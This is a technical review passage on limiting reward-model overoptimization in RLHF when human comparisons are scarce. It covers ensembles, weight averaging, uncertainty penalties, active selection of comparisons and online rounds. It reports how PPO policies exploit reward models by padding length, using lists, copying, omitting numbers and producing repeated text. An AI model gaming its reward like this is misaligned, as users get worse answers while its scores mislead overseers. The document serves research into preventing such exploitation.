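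The two teams also disagree about how to combine the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the mean usually worked best or nearly best, and that the worst-case rule was generally inferior, although conservative rules did slightly better on summarization with the smaller reward models. Coste and colleagues saw the mean fail with very small models and many wrong labels. Conservative rules seem to help when the individual reward models are poor, as they are for a developer with few comparisons.

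### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues looked at what their policies wrote after PPO and found five exploits that a pretraining ensemble did not prevent:

- **Lists.** On the assistant task, about half of the answers became lists, just as with some of the individual reward models.
- **Long summaries.** Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- **Copying.** The longest passage that a summary copied from the post also doubled.
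- **Short summaries.** When the reward was for factual consistency, news summaries became shorter.
- **Missing numbers.** The same summaries increasingly left out figures.

The length exploits run in opposite directions on the two tasks, so they can't come from a general bias toward long text in language models. Each follows from what the labels rewarded. In the Reddit comparisons, the preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more. On the factual task, a summary could avoid numerical errors by leaving out numbers. PPO turned slight tendencies in the data into very large ones, and no member of the ensemble gave the resulting summaries a low score.

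The members may have agreed so far from their training data because they all extrapolated in the same direction. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it for inputs unlike any in the data. In the earlier example, answer quality peaks at 200 words, but the comparisons cover only answers of 50 to 150 words. Five reward models trained on those comparisons might learn to give 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 points per hundred words.

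| Length | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.96 |
| 800 words | 16.0 | 14.4 | 15.36 |

All three rules give the very bad 800-word answer the higher score. The variance penalty grows faster than the reward, but the penalized score keeps rising until answers reach 10,000 words. More comparisons of the same kind would make the problem worse, because they would bring the five slopes closer together and shrink the penalty without correcting the error.

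### What members of an ensemble can't disagree about

Suppose that each reward model's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the error variance to 60% of a single model's, and a thousand models reduce it only to about 50%.

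Shared labelers, a shared base model and shared comparisons all raise ρ. Shared comparisons are a particular problem with small datasets, because members trained on the same sample have part of its sampling error in common, and that is the error an ensemble is supposed to remove. If answers that restate the question happened to win more often in that sample, all five models can learn to reward restating. An ensemble does remove error that varies by chance between models trained on the same sample, such as error in how each model scores answers that fall between those it saw.

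The scores that Eisenstein and colleagues published give a rough idea of how much overestimation a fine-tuning ensemble can detect. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 0.25 points higher than models from the same pretraining run did, and 0.53 points higher than models from other pretraining runs did. So about half of the visible overestimate came from the fine-tuning seed, and the rest from the pretraining run. For the two smaller model sizes, the seed accounted for less than a third. These gaps don't include errors common to all 25 models.

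Training each ensemble member on a different random part of the data imitates drawing separate samples. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave each comparison a weight of either 2 or 0 for each member, so every reward model learned from about half of the comparisons. If an answer won a comparison by luck, about half of the members are not trained on that comparison, which can make the members' predictions differ. But each member also learns from less data, so Coste and colleagues gave every member the whole dataset.

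Gleave and Irving then checked whether ensemble members disagree more where their reward predictions are wrong. They trained a reward model on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions and compared each ensemble's disagreement on a pair of summaries with its error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 at best, with 42 members, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Weighting the comparisons at random seemed to help slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error.

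They attributed this to the ensemble members sharing a base model. Fine-tuning needs few comparisons because the reward model stays close to the pretrained language model, but this also makes the members similar to each other. Extrapolating from their results, they guessed that thousands of members might be enough. They tested only summarization, and the correlation could be better on a task with more varied answers.

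They also found that reward models trained on more comparisons gave better-calibrated probabilities: predictions made with 80% confidence were right closer to 80% of the time. This suggests that a developer with very few comparisons may be relying on a poor estimate of uncertainty. Even a well-calibrated model's uncertainty may only reflect how often labelers disagree, though, which is different from useful disagreement between ensemble members.

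### Cheaper ensembles

Five reward models take five times the memory and computation of one, and PPO needs a score for every answer the policy writes. Several teams have tried to keep the benefit of an ensemble with less memory and computation.

The simplest way to reduce an ensemble's computation is to give one language model several output layers, or heads, that each combine the same features differently. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and took the lowest of their scores. They trained a policy with PPO for 15 epochs and measured gold reward with a 6.7-billion-parameter model. Gold reward rose and then fell with a single reward model, but with three heads it stayed about as high as with three separate models. They chose three heads, saying that earlier work had found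 no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable gap between three members and four.

The members of an ensemble can also share one language model through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them for each member. If W is a frozen matrix of weights, each member uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, cite a comparison by Shun Zhang and colleagues in which LoRA ensembles did about as well as full ones in best-of-n, while ensembles of last layers helped little. That fits poorly with the result from Ahmed and colleagues, perhaps partly because PPO differs from best-of-n.

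The members of a LoRA ensemble are small corrections to the same model, so they tend to be alike. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore added a training term that pushes the members' A matrices to point in different directions. During PPO, they subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation of the five members' scores from the reward. They tested the method on summaries, with labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model, and on assistant answers, with labels from people.

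On summaries, the policy still overoptimized when it maximized the diverse ensemble's mean reward, but subtracting the standard deviation from the mean prevented this. Diversity also made the uncertainty estimates more informative. Disagreement in an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose sharply within the first 50 nats and then no longer separated good answers from overoptimized ones, while disagreement in the diverse ensemble rose gradually.

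Zhai and colleagues also explain why a KL penalty can't replace an uncertainty penalty. With a KL penalty of strength β, an answer that has become half as likely as it was at the start of training gets a bonus of 0.69β. When the policy occasionally writes a bad answer that has become rarer, the KL term therefore adds to its reward. An uncertainty penalty avoids this problem because it depends on the answer itself. However, Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that it may also discourage good but unusual answers.

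Their evidence on the human-labeled task is weaker. The gold reward came from a 3-billion-parameter model, which was smaller than the 7-billion-parameter reward models it was used to evaluate. They chose it because it had been trained on more data.

### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several copies of a pretrained model with different settings and data orders, then averaged the copies' weights into one reward model before scoring anything. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. The averaging works because copies that start from the same pretrained model stay close enough to each other, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would produce nonsense.

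Averaging weights also favors widely shared features more than averaging scores does. Ramé and colleagues analyze a simplified model with two layers, one that detects features and one that sets how much each feature counts. If a fraction p of the copies learns a feature, averaging their scores makes its contribution proportional to p. Averaging their weights shrinks the feature in both layers, so its contribution is proportional to p². Suppose that 90% of the copies learn a sound feature and 20% learn a quirk that fits some mislabeled comparisons. The sound feature then counts 4.5 times as much as the quirk under score averaging and about 20 times as much under weight averaging.

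The experiments support this analysis. When the team flipped 25% of the training labels, weight averaging memorized fewer of the wrong labels than score averaging did, and it was more accurate on summaries from other policies. This helps with small, noisy datasets, but it depends on different copies learning different quirks, because a quirk that every copy learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight.

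The labels came from a large PaLM model, which also judged the results. Ramé and colleagues trained policies with a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. A policy trained against a weight-averaged reward model beat one trained against the best single model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten copies instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise the peak. Weight averaging also beat a score-averaging ensemble, though that ensemble had only two members because of its computing demands.

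Weight averaging requires reward models that share a pretraining run. It therefore can't correct errors that come from that run, and it can't use differences between pretraining runs, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the most valuable kind of diversity.

### Estimating uncertainty with one model

A single reward model can also estimate how uncertain its scores are. The method that Yang and colleagues used, called the Laplace approximation, starts from a trained reward model and asks how sharply the fit to the comparisons gets worse as each weight changes. If changing a weight soon spoils the fit, the data have pinned it down. If the fit hardly changes, many values are plausible. The approximation turns this curvature into a normal distribution over the weights, and then into a standard deviation for the score of each answer. The policy or the best-of-n procedure uses

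score − k × standard deviation

or the same formula with the variance, where k sets the strength of the penalty.

An example with two features shows what this can do when comparisons are scarce. Before any comparisons, each feature's weight is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers with the first feature won 731 of 1,000 comparisons against otherwise identical answers. The second feature appeared in only one comparison, which the answer with that feature won.

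| Record of the feature | Best estimate of its weight | Standard deviation | Estimate minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won 731 of 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| Won its only comparison | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.50 |

The penalty hardly changes the weight of the well-tested feature but makes the lucky one count against a response. An ensemble would miss this difference, because five copies of such a simple model, trained to convergence on the same comparisons from different seeds, would all arrive at 0.40. Real networks can fit the same data in many ways, so the members of an ensemble would differ somewhat, but not necessarily in proportion to how little evidence the data provide.

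Yang and colleagues applied the method to a 70-million-parameter reward model with LoRA, using simulated labels from the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. Their evidence that the uncertainty penalty helps comes from best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, where gold reward eventually fell with the plain reward model and the penalty improved results considerably. Penalizing variance worked perhaps slightly better than penalizing standard deviation. Their example of overoptimization comes from PPO and is more extreme than anything best-of-n produces. The answer repeats variations on "ensure quality and quality", with a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9.

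AdvPO, a 2024 method by Xiaoying Zhang and colleagues, calculates uncertainty from the reward model's last layer only and trains the policy against the worst case within the resulting range. This is much closer to the theory of pessimism than an ensemble is. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such a calculation treats the features from pretraining as fixed, so it covers only the uncertainty from having a finite set of comparisons. They found that those features are a large source of disagreement between reward models.

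Some newer reward models learn to express uncertainty during training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes 2025 work by Lou and colleagues that separates two kinds of uncertainty. Each reward model's output layer predicts a distribution of scores, which represents real disagreement about an answer, and an ensemble of these models represents uncertainty from a lack of data. More comparisons reduce only the second kind. These models scored higher on RewardBench and improved both best-of-n and PPO, though the RewardBench gain is weak evidence because that benchmark tracks other tests poorly. The 2026 paper proposes a reward model that treats the reward as a random quantity and updates its estimate from a few examples in the prompt.

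### How many comparisons is an ensemble worth?

Coste and colleagues came closest to measuring whether ensembles make up for missing comparisons. They tested single models and ensembles at several dataset sizes, with and without label noise, after best-of-12,500 sampling and after 3,000 steps of PPO. They conclude that an ensemble adds to the benefit of more data, rather than helping only when data is scarce or only when it is plentiful. But they reached this conclusion by testing ensembles against single models trained on the same amount of data. It doesn't establish that five models trained on 10,000 comparisons match one trained on 20,000 or 40,000, and Coste and colleagues don't estimate how many comparisons an ensemble can replace.

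Of the other experiments in this section, only Gleave and Irving's varied the number of comparisons, and those experiments did not optimize a policy. The tests of shared heads, LoRA ensembles, weight averaging and the Laplace approximation each compared methods on a fixed amount of data, so none of them can show whether its method works with 2,000 comparisons.

The formula for correlated errors gives an idea of the possible range. If error variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, an ensemble of k models is worth a dataset larger by a factor of

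k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between members' errors | Five models are worth | The most any number of models is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 times the data | No limit |
| 0.25 | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.25 times | 1.3 times |

Nobody has measured how strongly the errors of ensemble members correlate when the reward models are trained on a few thousand human comparisons. Some exploits get high scores from every ensemble member, which suggests that the correlation is high among the answers PPO reaches, where it matters most.

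Estimates of how many comparisons an ensemble can replace also vary widely when they are based on held-out accuracy. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment with human labels, accuracy rose from 68.5% for a single model to 72.0% for the diverse LoRA ensemble. If each doubling of the comparisons adds one point, a gain that large would otherwise take about 11 times as many comparisons. On summaries, the same method gained 0.3 points, equivalent to about 1.2 times as many. The larger gain may come partly from LoRA itself, since the single model had all of its weights fine-tuned.

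Results from Eisenstein and colleagues allow a more informative, though still indirect, comparison. On the assistant task, the accuracy gap between their smallest and largest reward models was about what a five- or sixfold difference in data would produce. With the best KL penalty for each, PPO reached an average score of 1.43 with a single small model and 2.32 with a single large one. A pretraining ensemble of five small models raised the score to 1.75, about a third of the way to the large model's score. A fine-tuning ensemble raised it to 1.50, less than a tenth of the way. A larger model may have advantages beyond its accuracy, so these fractions could understate how much additional data an ensemble can replace.

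An ensemble is still worth training for a small project. Training four more copies of a reward model on 5,000 comparisons takes little time next to labeling another 5,000, which would take more than 150 hours at about 32 summaries an hour. But it is risky to optimize much further just because the copies agree. In Tien and colleagues' robot feeding task, a few comparisons that included a spoon behind the patient's head would have revealed the error, but an ensemble could not have if every member had learned that moving the spoon further forward is better.

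## Can better-chosen comparisons replace more comparisons?

With simulated labelers, choosing comparisons well can greatly reduce the number needed. In the strongest result so far, a policy trained with fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched one trained with 200,000 collected in advance. Some of that gain came from choosing informative pairs of answers, and some from comparing the policy's latest answers instead of its earliest ones. The evidence from human labels is much weaker, and the first attempt to choose human comparisons for a language model found no gain.

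### An early attempt that found no gain

In active learning, the model selects which examples people label. Christiano and colleagues used it for robots and Atari games, asking people about the clips on which several reward models disagreed most. Gleave and Irving counted improvements in about three-quarters of those tasks, then tried active learning on a language model, using Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of Reddit summaries.

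They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of only one, until the reward model had 4,096 labels. They tested three ways of choosing that one:

- **Least confidence.** Take the comparison whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%.
- **Most disagreement.** Take the comparison on which the predictions of an ensemble vary most.
- **Thompson sampling.** Pick one ensemble member at random and take the comparison for which it predicts the highest reward.

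None of these produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice, with either 1,024 or 4,096 labels.

Selecting pairs by least confidence can waste labels. A prediction of 50% can mean either that the reward model has learned too little or that labelers are split, in which case one more label adds almost no information. Disagreement among reward models should separate the two cases. Suppose five reward models predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for one pair of summaries, and all predict 50% for another. Both sets of predictions average 50%, but only the first pair shows a disagreement that labels could settle.

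Gleave and Irving mostly blame the ensemble for the failure, because its members' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors. The test also left little room for improvement, since the same reward model agreed with labelers only about 62% of the time even when trained on all the comparisons. Comparisons were also chosen only from existing pairs, when new pairs might have been more informative.

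### Building pairs from a hundred answers

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used Google's small Gemini Nano model to write 100 answers to each prompt. The selection method then picked two of them for a simulated labeler, based on the larger Gemini Pro, to compare. The reward model consisted of 10 small networks on top of a frozen Gemini Nano. Each network started from different random weights, and a training penalty pulled it back toward those weights, so the networks' scores continued to differ where there were few comparisons to train on.

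The best method was double Thompson sampling. It draws one of the 10 networks at random, takes the answer that network scores highest, and then repeats this to get a second answer. If the two answers match, it draws again. The labeler therefore compares two answers that each have some chance of being the best.

Dwaracherla and colleagues measured progress by having the reward model pick the best of 100 answers and the simulated labeler compare those picks with ordinary Gemini Nano answers. Double Thompson sampling matched the results of 30,000 random pairs with only about a tenth as many comparisons. Choosing the pair with the most disagreement worked very well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that it kept gathering information about answers already known to be poor. A method that favored high-scoring answers without estimating uncertainty also did much worse than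 double Thompson sampling.

Random pairs are at a disadvantage in this test because only about 2% of them include an answer from the model's top 1%, which is roughly where best-of-100 picks its answers. Active selection supplies comparisons in that range, where the reward model will later have to choose. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on ordinary pairs of summaries, where such an improvement would hardly show, so the two results don't really conflict.

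The tenfold saving may be somewhat overstated. The training procedure kept only the latest 3,200 comparisons, whereas a developer with 30,000 random comparisons would normally train on all of them. Dwaracherla and colleagues also did not train the policy, so they could not see whether PPO would exploit the reward model.

### One round with a policy that keeps learning

An overlapping team at Google DeepMind added policy training two years later. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on topics from creative writing to science. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human labelers. It sampled each label using Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the labels were noisy.

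They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the compared answers | How it picks the pair | When the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | At random | After all the comparisons |
| Periodic | Policy from the last retraining | At random | After every 25,600 comparisons, restarting each time |
| Online | Current policy | At random from 16 answers | After every 64 comparisons |
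| Information-directed | Current policy | Most disagreement among 16 answers | After every 64 comparisons |

One round of the information-directed algorithm works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. For every pair, each of 100 small output heads on the reward model predicts the probability that the first answer will win. The algorithm selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.
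3. The simulated labeler chooses between the two answers.
4. The 64 new labels update the main reward model, including the language model underneath. They also update the 100 heads, with that language model frozen.
5. The main reward model's predictions then update the policy. The policy learns from the labeled pairs and from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, then from the best and worst answers to another 64 prompts that need no labels at all.

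Each head combines a trained network with a fixed random one. The random networks keep the heads' predictions different until training on comparisons brings them together. Together, the heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters, so this takes far less compute than training 100 separate reward models.

Random selection can waste labels on pairs with little disagreement between the starting reward model's heads. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the heads disagreed least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so a labeler's choice between them is close to random. They disagreed most on "positive" and "Neutral.", where a labeler's choice shows which answer is right.

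With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the information-directed policy matched the offline policy trained on 200,000. Each policy's score was how often the simulated labeler preferred its answers to the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts. At about 32 human comparisons an hour, the rate in Stiennon and colleagues' project, labeling would take about 625 hours instead of 6,250.

### How much comes from choosing the pairs?

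Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and the choice of pairs each bring a very large gain, but they quantify only the combined gain. The effect of pair choice is easier to isolate because the online and information-directed algorithms both sample 16 answers from the current policy and update after every 64 labels. The online algorithm sends the labeler a random pair, while the information-directed algorithm sends the pair with the most disagreement and performed better. The information-directed reward model also has a more complex main output head, but that head did not help the other algorithms.

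The gain from fresh data is harder to isolate because the offline and online algorithms also train their policies differently. The offline policy learns from random pairs of its own answers, while the online policy learns partly from the best and worst of 16. Some of the tenfold gain may therefore come from better policy training, which a developer with a fixed dataset could copy without collecting new labels. Results from the periodic algorithm at 20,000 comparisons can't separate the effect of fresh data from that of policy training, because that algorithm is identical to the offline one until its first update, after 25,600 comparisons.

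Choosing the pairs with the most disagreement won here after falling behind in 2024, probably because the candidates now came from a policy that was still learning. Once the policy stops writing poor answers, the algorithm can no longer use labels on them. Fresh data and the choice of pairs probably reinforce each other in this way, so it may not be possible to separate their contributions to the tenfold gain.

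### The collapse of earlier online runs

Earlier online algorithms often improved for a while and then got drastically worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the signal that trains the policy. For a pair of answers Y and Y′, the signal for Y is

signal = P(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε

where the reward model supplies the probability and ε is a small positive number. A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Each pair enters training in both orders. If the reward model gives the better answer a 70% chance of winning, the two signals without ε are +0.2 and −0.2. With ε = 0.05, a value chosen here only for illustration, they become +0.25 and −0.15.

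The extra term probably works because making an answer less likely shifts probability to other text, which may be worse than either answer. When the upward and downward pushes cancel out, they don't keep the policy close to the kind of text it already writes. With ε, the net push on the policy's own answers is slightly upward.

Two simpler remedies, keeping a version of the policy from before the collapse and lowering the learning rate, gave worse results. The team also tried updating the policy directly from comparisons, with no reward model. This did somewhat better than the offline algorithm but could not match the online one.

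The term ε contains no information about labelers' preferences, so a shortage of comparisons was probably not the main cause of the collapse. A developer who sees quality fall during online training should check the training method before paying for more labels.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million well-chosen comparisons would match a billion offline ones. They did not run an experiment of that size. They fitted the curve

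win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of the information-directed and offline algorithms, where n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are fitted separately for each. They then extended both curves.

The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the projection extends the information-directed curve fivefold and the offline curve 5,000-fold. The projection is also very sensitive to b. A tenfold gain at 20,000 comparisons and a thousandfold gain at a million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed algorithm. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million comparisons would be about 230-fold.

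The curve is also based on the assumption that the win rate keeps climbing toward 100%. Dwaracherla and colleagues saw all their curves level off, which they attributed to the limited capacity of their reward models. A 9-billion-parameter reward model presumably has a higher limit, but it must still have one. Because the thousandfold gain is extrapolated, unlike the measured tenfold gain, it shouldn't be used to set a labeling budget.

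### Would it work with people?

The same simulated labeler supplied the labels and judged the results, so a more efficient algorithm may also learn the labeler's errors faster. The labeler is much larger than the policy, which makes its choices harder to imitate but doesn't remove errors that language models share.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing queries only for their informativeness can produce ones that are difficult for people to answer. Simulated labels don't reflect this difficulty. If harder pairs reduced labelers' accuracy from 77% to 63%, each label would carry less than a quarter as much information by the earlier estimate, and much of a tenfold gain would disappear.

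Timing is another obstacle because each round depends on the labels from the one before, and at 64 comparisons per round, 20,000 comparisons take about 313 rounds. A team of 64 labelers could finish a round in a couple of minutes, but would then have to wait for the models to update. Larger batches would reduce the waiting but make the answers somewhat staler. Bai and colleagues used a much slower version of the same idea, with weekly updates and crowdworkers.

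A developer can also choose prompts instead of pairs, which avoids the waiting. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each prompt and used an existing reward model to predict which answer in each pair would be preferred. They kept the prompts whose predictions varied most. A prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?" gets nearly the same answer every time, so comparing its answers provides little information.

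Guo and colleagues trained a better policy on the top 10% of prompts in UltraFeedback than on the full dataset. GPT-4 supplied the labels, though the paper describes them as human. They also used direct preference optimization, so the result provides little evidence about exploitation of a reward model. Selecting the prompts requires a reward model that already works. Even one with a billion parameters was good enough, but a developer short of comparisons would have to get it from someone else.

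### Why fresh comparisons limit exploitation

Fresh comparisons save labels and, as in the Atari games, also correct the reward model where the policy has begun to exploit it. Gao and colleagues estimated how much this correction helps using their PPO formula, R = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round covers d/k and gains

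(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

Adding up k such rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so repeated rounds add βd log k to gold reward. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 1/3, covering the distance to the single-round peak in four rounds adds 3.4 to the gold reward of 2.5, for a total of 5.9.

The extra gain comes entirely through β. Under Gao and colleagues' interpretation of the two coefficients, this means repeated rounds help with poor coverage but not with selection on noise.

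The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model is as reliable around the current policy as the first was around the starting one. It also assumes that distances add up from round to round. If both assumptions held for any number of rounds, running each of k rounds to its own peak would multiply the gain by k, which can't continue forever. Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some number of rounds, and the formula is unreliable at very short distances. The formula also leaves out the number of comparisons per round, and splitting 20,000 comparisons into four rounds of 5,000 would probably change α and β.

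### Four rounds in practice

Wolf and colleagues ran an experiment with four rounds, each adding 1,000 new simulated comparisons. Their results support the general idea but not the simple formula. Gold reward improved from round to round, but the gains leveled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained in the fourth. In every round, the reward model's scores again diverged from the gold scores once the policy had moved far enough.

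The results depended heavily on what carried over between rounds. The best approach was to train each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from its original version. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst. That policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. One reason is that its answers had become too uniform for training to find better ones. Starting each round from a blend of the old and new policies' weights worked better on average, but it did not fix the runs that had overoptimized most.

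The formula assumes that the policy continues from where it stopped, which is the approach that failed here. But its rounds are short, while Wolf and colleagues ran PPO for 6,000 steps per round, which took the first round far past its peak. The online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues continued with one policy through hundreds of very short rounds and kept improving. A developer who wants to continue with the same policy should therefore collect new comparisons often and stop each round early, but one who can collect only a few large batches is safer restarting the policy.

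Keeping the old reward models was a poor substitute for keeping the old comparisons. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or weights of every round's model worked about as well as using only the latest model. With 160-million-parameter models, by the fourth round, averaging the scores worked almost as well as pooling the comparisons. Pooling costs little compared with labeling, so small projects have no reason to throw comparisons away.

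Fresh answers can still make uninformative pairs. Li and Yan analyze exploration methods that favor answers whose advantage over a fixed standard is uncertain. In their example, answer A has a reward of 1, and answers B and C have rewards of 0. A method that measures uncertainty relative to A can favor B and C because their gaps to A are unknown. If it then draws both answers in a pair from its exploration policy, it mostly compares B with C, which gives no information about either answer's gap to A.

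Li and Yan prove that the method can make no real progress for a number of comparisons exponential in r/β, where r is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that this lasts for about 11,000 comparisons. Comparing every new answer with one from the starting policy is also inefficient if that policy is poor, because the new answer nearly always wins and the label provides little information. Li and Yan recommend comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that both answers get better as the policy improves. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay. Their analysis covers a fixed set of answers to a single prompt.

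### Starting from forum votes

A project can also reduce the number of human comparisons it needs by first training the reward model on comparisons that are easier to collect. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced this stage and called it preference model pretraining. After ordinary language training, the model learns to prefer popular answers on StackExchange and Reddit, and to prefer Wikipedia text from before vandalism to the vandalized version. It then trains on the small dataset the project cares about.

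With 500 or 5,000 pairs in that final dataset, the extra stage significantly improved accuracy for large models, with up to 52 billion parameters. But the result is an average over seven tests, and only one of them, Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, consists of human comparisons of answers. In the others, a model picks the sensible ending of a passage or makes moral judgments with known labels.

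Wang and colleagues tested the idea on larger datasets. They took their *WorldPM* reward models, which they had trained on 15 million pairs from StackExchange, and fine-tuned them on three preference datasets. For comparison, they fine-tuned ordinary language models of the same size on the same data. The table shows how many points of accuracy the StackExchange training added. The objective tests cover mathematics, coding, science and following instructions, and the gains are averages over eight of them. The human test uses choices by Chatbot Arena users.

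| Fine-tuning dataset | Objective tests, 7 billion parameters | Objective tests, 72 billion | Human choices, 7 billion | Human choices, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2*, 7,000 comparisons | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The forum training helped most with the smallest dataset, whose labels came from trained annotators. Wang and colleagues describe all three datasets as human, but GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, so the rows differ in label source as well as dataset size.

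The 72-billion-parameter model did better with forum training plus 7,000 comparisons than with 100,000 comparisons and no forum training. Its average accuracy on the objective tests was 74.9%, compared with 72.2%, and its accuracy on human choices was 66.7%, compared with 65.1%. With 800,000 comparisons and no forum training, it did better still, at 78.1% and 68.1%.

The gains are smaller on human choices, where a reward model is hardest to replace, than on objective tests. If each doubling of the number of comparisons adds one point of accuracy, a gain of 1.9 points would match the effect of collecting nearly four times as many comparisons. This conversion is rough because the rate comes from other datasets and Wang and colleagues adjusted their scores for length and formatting.

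The better reward models also chose better answers. In best-of-64, about 3.2 nats of optimization, forum training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on Arena Hard from 65.9 to 70.3 when the fine-tuning data was *HelpSteer2*. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter policy against each of two 72-billion-parameter reward models, only one of which had forum training. Both reward models learned from the company's own preference data, whose size the paper doesn't give. The policy trained against the forum-trained model scored higher on all eight benchmarks, including 64.5 versus 56.6 on an internal coding test. Neither experiment continued until quality fell, so it is unclear whether forum training delays exploitation or only improves the answers before exploitation begins.
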